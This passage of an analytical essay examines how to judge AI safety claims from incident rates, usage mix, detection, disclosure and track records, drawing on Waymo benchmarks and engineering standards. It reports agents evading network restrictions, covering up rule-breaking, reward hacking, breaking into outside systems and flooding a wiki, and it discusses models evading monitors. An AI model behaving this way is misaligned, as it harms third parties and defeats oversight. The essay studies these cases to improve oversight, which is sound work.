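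Kusano and colleagues matched the human benchmark to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operated, rather than using the average American driver's crash rate. This is a form of indirect standardisation in which human crash rates replace the old model's category rates, and the roads Waymo used supply the usage mix.

In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen and colleagues (2024), also at Waymo, measured how much the choice of roads affects the human crash rate used as a benchmark. They divided counties into small areas and weighted human crash rates by how much Waymo drove in each. In San Francisco, the weighting raised the benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on the severity of the crash, because the taxis drove more in places where people crash more. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. A taxi exactly as safe as a human driver on the same San Francisco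 streets could therefore have looked up to 47% more dangerous than the county average.

Detection also differs between the two groups, because driverless-car companies have to report crashes that a human driver might never mention. Waymo's researchers adjust for this with a US government estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the human rate by the remaining 68% raises it by 47%, which is as large as the largest adjustment for location.

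Waymo employees wrote both studies and chose which features to match. Matching by place and road type may still miss differences in weather or traffic. But the comparison is stronger than most available for language models. Miles are a natural unit of exposure, police keep records that the company doesn't control, and human drivers provide a benchmark on the same streets. There are few comparable records of how often people make harmful mistakes in office work or programming.

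As driverless cars become more capable, they can also start driving on new kinds of roads. In November 2025, Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways, which its earlier benchmarks had left out. A crash rate for city streets can't show how safe freeway rides are, so the company needs a separate freeway benchmark and enough freeway miles to compare with it.

### What published rates can support

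Anthropic published monitoring figures for Mythos Preview in several units, which shows how hard such figures can be to compare. It reported that attempts to get around restrictions in internal use occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and that clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in fewer than 0.0002%. During training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic gave only a count, fewer than 10, for attempts to manipulate an automated judge by planting instructions in submitted work.

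The training figure looks at least five times as high as the internal-use figure, but the first is per episode and the second is per completion, which are different amounts of work. If a typical coding session has 50 completions and the attempts are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion is about 0.5% per session, ten times the training figure. If the attempts are concentrated in a few sessions, the rate per session is much lower. The tasks in training also differ from the ones staff give the model. The two figures therefore can't show whether the model behaves better in use than in training.

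Limits such as "fewer than 0.01%" also hide trends. A later model's rate could be ten times lower or almost twice as high, and the published figure might change only from "fewer than 0.01%" to "fewer than 0.02%". Reporting the number of incidents and the number of completions would be more useful.

Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, but warned that they may be more common in other deployments. Suppose the model has something to cover up, such as a rule it has already broken, in one Claude Code transcript in 1,000. The cover-up rate among those transcripts could then be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the same model had something to cover up in one transcript in 10 at another company, the overall rate there could be as high as 1 in 10,000, a hundred times Anthropic's limit. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version of Mythos Preview.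 By the rule of three, that result would establish a limit of one in a million only if Anthropic had monitored about three million of that version's transcripts.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, distortion of beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships.

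Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that month, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model. The trend comes from a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, so it could reflect a change in who leaves feedback. It could also reflect people coming to trust AI more.

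A change in the usage mix alone could produce such a rise. Suppose the rate is 5 per 1,000 in personal conversations and 0.5 per 1,000 in all others. If personal conversations grow from 5% to 10% of the total, the overall rate rises 31%, from 0.725 to 0.95 per 1,000, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Standardising by subject would remove this effect, but it would not correct for a change in who leaves feedback. People gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to the average one, so the share of worrying conversations in the data could rise just because satisfied users became more likely to leave feedback. A random sample of all conversations from each period would avoid that problem.

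Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, avoids both difficulties by giving every model the same jobs. Its test of reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, covers 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

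Gray Swan averages the results over the 25 scenarios, which in effect gives a standardised rate whose reference mix assigns each scenario 4% of use. Changes in what customers ask for can't explain a difference as large as the one between Astra and Gemini Flash, so the tracker is good evidence that the models behave differently in these situations. But it doesn't measure incident rates. Customers could see more cheating from Astra than from a worse model used only for chat if they gave Astra far more jobs in which cheating is possible. Two models with similar scores, such as Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%, could change places under a different mix of scenarios.

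### How detection and disclosure change the count

The number of incidents that the public learns about is the product of four things:

**Published incidents = exposure × true rate × share detected × share published**

Suppose a company's models cause 200 incidents one year, of which it detects 60 and publishes six. The next year they cause 150 incidents. The company detects 120 of these because its monitoring has improved, and publishes 60 because its disclosure policy is more open. The published count rises tenfold while the true number falls by a quarter, so judging the company by its published incidents would penalise it for improving.

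OpenAI's list of misbehaving agents is a real case in which several of these factors changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases by 16 October 2026, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June. To turn this count into a rate, we would need to know how much the agents ran each month and how much of that work OpenAI monitored. The number of customer conversations would be the wrong denominator because several cases arose in training or testing.

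The cluster in May and June doesn't show that OpenAI's agents have behaved better since. The four cases published that week all happened in June, but OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. With such delays, the most recent months will nearly always look safer than they were. A company can correct for this if it records when each incident happened and when someone found it. If past records show that it finds only half of its incidents within three months, it should double its count for a month that ended three months ago. For the latest month or two, the correction would be too uncertain to be much use.

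Forlini also quotes OpenAI's response to the incidents. The company blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should lower the incident count by sharply reducing the opportunity to interfere with outside websites. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, which should raise the count by detecting a larger share of incidents. A fall in break-ins to outside systems would be good news, but the cause might be the models' loss of internet access rather than less willingness to break in.

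Running the new monitor on old records separates a change in detection from a change in behaviour, just as rerunning a new usage classifier separates a change in classification from a change in usage. Suppose the old monitor found 60 incidents in last year's records and the new one finds 160 in the same records. If the new monitor finds 120 this year with the same exposure, incidents have fallen by a quarter, but comparing 120 with the original 60 would make them appear to have doubled.

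The share of incidents that OpenAI publishes changed as well. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company had kept the episode off its list because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". A list compiled that way shows how many kinds of misbehaviour the company has seen, but not how often each happens. Later that month the company published a policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to raise safety issues. Both steps should increase the published count even if the agents behave no worse.

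The wiki episode also shows how hard it is to define one incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. That could be one incident, 17,000, or as many incidents as there were agents involved. Counting root causes shows how many separate problems the company has to fix, while counting posts comes closer to measuring the burden on the people who ran the wiki. Either method is defensible, but a company that switches between them can make its incident rate appear to rise or fall when the underlying behavior hasn't changed.

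Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each decides what to reveal. METR's list of agent incidents relies mostly on public reports, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also supplied private information. But METR let any company withdraw without the public knowing, and let those that stayed redact what they had supplied. A company may therefore have few known incidents because it is safe, or because it monitors and publishes little.

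Legal reporting requirements reduce that freedom. No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, however, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have 15 days to tell the AI Office about a serious incident, or only two days if it is among the gravest. This should make the share of known incidents that companies report more consistent, but it will help less with incidents that companies never detect. To compare companies' incident rates, the AI Office would also need to know how much each company's models ran and on what kinds of work.

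## Judging safety claims that rest on past deployment

A developer releasing a new model can point to everything people did with its earlier models without serious harm. The track-record argument treats that history as evidence that the new model is safe too. It has five premises:

- Wide use: people used the earlier models heavily, including for work in which a serious fault could do harm.
- Detection: if those models had been seriously misaligned, someone would have noticed.
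- Clean record: nobody noticed anything of that kind.
- Similar model: the new model resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter.
- Similar use: people will give it similar work, with similar permissions and supervision.

An invented example shows how much depends on the last two. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its training process produces models with a dangerous tendency, and a 90% chance that wide use would expose such a tendency. After a clean deployment, the chance that the old model is dangerous falls to (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 1.1%. Now suppose there is a 70% chance that the new model and its use are close enough to the old for this record to apply. If they aren't, the developer is back at 10%:

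**Chance the new model is dangerous = chance the record applies × chance after the clean record + chance it doesn't apply × chance before it**

This gives 0.7 × 1.1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.8%. Detecting every fault in the old model would lower the result only to 3%, while raising the chance that the record applies from 70% to 95% would lower it to 1.5%. The developer therefore gains more from finding out how use of the new model will differ than from another clean year with the old one.

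### Whether anyone would have noticed

In its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic defends the detection premise by arguing that its earlier models could not reliably hide lasting misaligned goals across so much use, so there should have been warning signs if one had pursued them. The company admits that a model could in principle avoid getting caught by acting only in ways that go unnoticed for months, but considers this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

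Four incidents later showed that Anthropic could miss serious behaviour even when a model wasn't hiding it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

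Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which was from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff came across it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Between January and August, Anthropic published two assessments that rated the risk as very low, and both used experience with earlier models as evidence for that rating.

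Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has now found the worst break-ins to outside systems. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage inside a closed network, which the software might not flag because it might leave no sign of internet access.

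A clean record can also be partly due to chance. In a larger attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Anthropic's lack of an equally severe incident is "partly a matter of luck". This is one insider's opinion, but severe incidents are rare enough that a developer with one and a developer with none may well have equally dangerous models. A developer should therefore count near misses in its record, along with incidents at companies that train models in similar ways.

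### Whether a setting can change the result

The incidents are a direct test of the similar-use premise because the models had unusual access and instructions. The models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its released models, as is standard in such tests.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic first told Congress the cases were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cases to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. The two explanations are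 compatible, since the misconfiguration gave the models an opportunity and the tendencies affected what they did with it. Years of use without that opportunity would have revealed little about how the models would behave when they had it.

In a separate case, the UK's AISI had deliberately turned internet access on, so misconfiguration can't explain what happened. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. The test combined an order to attack a network, open internet access and no cyber safeguards, which ordinary office work hardly ever does. A model could therefore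 have a very long clean record in offices and still have a failure rate of one in five under AISI's conditions.

Past deployment is better evidence of safety where use has changed little. In OpenAI's replays of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, three months of change in what people asked changed no category's failure rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. A chat product's record is therefore reasonable evidence about the next model's chats, but much weaker evidence about agents with access to a company's servers.

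### How Anthropic's use of the argument has changed

Anthropic's risk reports have come to rely on the track record less, as its models have grown more capable.

| Report | Main models | Risk rating | Place of past experience in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible | One of four main supports |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low | First part of the case |
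| Update, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Less weight than previously |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low | One of four supports for a single claim |

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) set conditions that future models must meet to be covered by its conclusion. It left out most evidence from Opus 4's deployment so that the same case could apply to similar models on release. Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but by the time Anthropic finished the pilot, there were already two models that did not meet them, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) treats this scope as part of the claim under review and agrees with the pilot's conclusion.

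The pilot's other supports were limits on what Opus 4 could do, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, and Anthropic's monitoring and security. The company warned that the risk could rise substantially if any of the four became much weaker.

By April, the premise that each new model was similar to earlier ones had weakened. The capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave past experience less weight. It still considered the argument valid, because the parts of model development that matter most for alignment had changed less. Staff also used the new model differently, often giving it wider access and less supervision. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic was worried about, so the company could not rely on limited permissions to rule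 any of them out. Anthropic also left customers' use out of its assessment because only a few customers had the model, a reason that would no longer apply after a general release.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" in August because of the cybersecurity incidents. The change is therefore evidence that new settings can expose old tendencies, but Anthropic did not attribute it to a measured shift in what customers ask for. Use inside the company was growing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff already used Model 2 heavily and found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks.

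As thezvi points out, the August report describes the situation on 15 July, a month before publication. At publication, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would invalidate the similar-model premise without warning from earlier releases.

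### Evidence that doesn't come from past use

Anthropic has never relied on the track record alone to argue that a model is safe. For Mythos Preview, it also used an alignment audit, an internal pilot, checks on training, and monitoring. This evidence can cover situations that users haven't yet created. For example, an auditor can give a model broad permissions in a simulated company before any customer does so in a real one.

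Anthropic had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose. It succeeded, but small changes to its normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, which suggests that this kind of misalignment is not easy to cause by accident. But the experiments used models from the much less capable Claude Sonnet 4 generation, which Anthropic says significantly limits its confidence that the result applies to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also checked its training environments and fixed numerous faults before training, but some got through.

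Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as often independent. How independent they are greatly affects the chance that they all miss the same problem. Suppose an audit, a monitor and everyday use each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can hide from all three, the figure rises to about 5.1%. Many claims in the August report depend on the same premise, that models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If that premise were false, the audit, the monitoring and the clean record would all be weaker evidence.

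Monitoring is most reassuring for harm that takes repeated attempts. Anthropic reasons that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would happen where they could be monitored, and that staff would act after detecting one. If a monitor catches 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. It has only a 30% chance of catching a single irreversible action, and even then staff may be too late to prevent the damage. This is why Anthropic assesses irreversible threats separately.

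### A conclusion that rests on limited capability

METR agreed with the August rating, but its reasons should make a reader cautious about extending it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that the public version leaves out, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

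The review was relatively light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

Limited capability is good evidence of safety while it lasts. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models to perform well, so a model would struggle to fake weakness for long. But small gains in reliability can greatly increase the chance that a complicated plan succeeds. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and the model must complete each one unnoticed. If it manages each step half the time, about one plan in 1,000 succeeds. If it manages each step 80% of the time, 11% succeed, about 110 times as many. If people also give the model three times as many jobs with the access the plan requires, the number of successful plans rises about 330-fold, even if the model is no more inclined to attempt one.

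People tend to delegate more to AI models as the models become more capable. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic described Opus 4 as unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. Anthropic counted this as a reason for low concern, and noted that the unreliability also greatly limited how widely staff used the model and what access they gave it. A more reliable successor removes that reason for low concern and the limits on use and access.

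The evidence also goes out of date quickly. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would have nearly doubled between the August report's cut-off in July and METR's review in October. METR (2026) also ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper bound on what the model can do. The model still misread some nuanced instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. Partly on that evidence, METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

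METR's reviews of a related risk, that models will automate AI research, also show a shrinking safety margin. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

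METR had much more access for the November review, but readers can check little of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help competitors. METR's agreement is therefore useful to outsiders mainly to the extent that they trust METR's judgement.

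### Proven-in-use credit and operational profiles

Engineers who build safety-critical equipment have long had rules for arguments from past use. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, lets them treat a component as "proven in use" if it meets certain requirements. The component must have a clearly restricted and specified function. Its past conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them, and its users must have had an effective way to detect and report failures. If the conditions of use differ, the engineers have to analyse the differences and cover them with other evidence, such as tests.

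A general-purpose language model fails the first condition because nobody can fully specify what it is for. A developer can come closer to meeting it by basing each safety claim on the record of one restricted use. For example, a claim that the model has summarised ten million documents without access to any tools describes a function that engineers could recognise, unlike a claim that it has served ten million users.

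The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows why the standard requires the same conditions. Its guidance software had an excellent record on Ariane 4, a less powerful rocket that gained horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5, the faster gain in speed made one value too large for the space the program allowed for it. The main guidance unit and its backup ran the same software, so both shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

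John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories presented a method for describing conditions of use in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An operational profile lists the operations a system performs in use and how likely each one is. Musa built it from the types of customer, the types of user within each, the modes in which they run the system, and the functions they use. Testers then choose test cases in the same proportions, so that the failure rate they measure predicts the one users will see.

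A usage mix is an operational profile for a model. The main difference is that the designers of a telephone exchange decide what operations it offers, whereas a model's users keep inventing new ones. For language models, Musa's method therefore also needs a category for work nobody anticipated and a rule for deciding when the profile is out of date.

### What current rules require when use changes

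The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains such a rule. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. For each of their most powerful models, signatories give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems, new tools, and serious incidents or near misses involving a similar model. For a company's most capable models, updates are due at least every six months, with some exceptions.

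The code doesn't specify how large a change in use must be to count as "material". A company could honestly conclude that a rise in autonomous work from 5% to 15% isn't material, while the AI Office concludes that it is. Numerical thresholds set in advance would settle most such disputes.

American rules focus more on changes to the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The framework must include any criteria the developer uses to trigger updates, but those criteria don't have to include a change in how the model is used. Developers also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, usually every three months, which could show whether they are delegating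 more to them.

### Stating the assumed use and choosing triggers

A developer can make a safety claim checkable by stating the use it assumes. For example, the claim might read, "The model fails fewer than 4 times per 10,000 requests, provided that long autonomous tasks make up no more than 18% of use and that a person approves any change to live systems." Anyone with a current usage profile can then check whether the claim still applies.

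The 18% comes from the category rates. In the first section's example, the new model fails 0.5 times per 10,000 routine requests and 20 times per 10,000 long tasks. The share of long tasks at which the overall rate reaches the limit is:

**Maximum share = (limit − routine rate) ÷ (long-task rate − routine rate)**

This gives (4 − 0.5) ÷ (20 − 0.5), or about 18%. The trigger for reassessment has to be lower than this maximum, because a reassessment takes time. If the share of long tasks is growing by 2 percentage points a month and a reassessment takes two months, the developer should start when the share reaches 14%. If the long-task rate could plausibly be as high as 30, the maximum share falls to about 12% and the trigger to 8%. Better measurement of the long-task rate therefore lets the developer wait longer before reassessing.

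Other changes need other kinds of trigger. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| Change | Possible trigger | Why the old evidence may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| More autonomous work | Long tasks reach 14% of use | The overall failure rate is nearing its limit |
| New permissions | A product first lets the model spend money, delete backups or change access controls without approval | The model had no earlier opportunity to fail in this way |
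| New sectors | Hospitals or power companies reach 0.5% of use | The same mistake could do far more harm |
| Learning in use | The model starts to keep memories or update itself between jobs | It may no longer behave like the model that built the record |
| Incident elsewhere | A similar model causes serious harm at any company | The detection or clean-record premise may be wrong |

New permissions are the easiest change to track, since the developer usually has to grant them or build the feature that allows them. Changes in a model that learns in use are the hardest to track, because they can happen without a release. The developer can keep a frozen copy of the model and give both versions the same tests each month to see how much the working version has changed.

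### Keeping triggers from firing constantly

A trigger that fires too often will soon have little effect, because staff will raise the threshold or approve renewals by habit. Suppose a developer checks 20 usage shares every week, and random variation gives each a 1% chance of crossing its threshold each time. That produces about ten false alarms a year. Requiring a share to cross its threshold two weeks in a row would cut this to about one every ten years if the weeks vary independently, but it would delay real alarms by a week. Holidays and tax deadlines can shift usage for two weeks or more, so the developer should also compare each share with the same season a year earlier.

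Steady growth can also cause repeated alarms. If autonomous work rises from 5% to 40% of use, a trigger at every 5-point increase fires seven times, while a trigger at every doubling fires three times, at 10%, 20% and 40%. The doubling trigger also responds to smaller increases early on than it does later, which is useful because the developer has the least experience with such work at the start.

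Most alarms don't justify a full reassessment. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, and few companies could produce one every month. An analyst can first reweight the existing category rates for the new usage mix, which may take a day. If the result is within the limit and no untested kind of work has grown, the developer can record the check and carry on. Otherwise it has to run new tests, and it can cap the growing kind of use until the results are in.

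Claims should also expire on a fixed date, in case the triggers miss something. METR tied its assessment of four AI companies to a window from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so readers know which period it describes. Because capabilities are growing so fast, a claim about autonomous work should probably last no more than six months without a check.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets a developer build a record for the new model under the conditions in which people will use it. The developer might release the model to staff first, then to selected customers, and then to everyone, widening permissions at each step.

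By the rule of three, a clean record of n sessions is compatible with an incident rate of up to 3 in n. A next stage with twice as many sessions could therefore still produce about six incidents, and one with ten times as many could produce about 30. If a single incident would be serious, the developer needs to expand deployment in smaller steps, or to have evidence from tests that the rate is lower than the record alone can establish.

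Early users also differ from later ones. Anthropic's engineers delegate far more than most customers, so use inside the company tests the model heavily on long coding jobs but provides little evidence about how it treats a distressed teenager or a hospital's records. A developer should therefore choose release stages that cover different kinds of use, and move to the next stage when each important kind has had enough exposure. If the developer instead waits a fixed number of weeks, they could pass without anyone trying the most important uses.

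Before the first stage, the developer should write down what would overturn its claim and what it will do in that case. Anthropic's April update has a section on observations that could change its assessment. The list is most useful if it covers failures of the evidence as well as of the model. For example, a developer could commit to reopening every current claim that relies on a clean record whenever it finds a serious incident more than three months after it happened. Under that rule, finding the January break-in in August would have reopened Anthropic's claims about every model whose case relied on experience with Opus 4.6.
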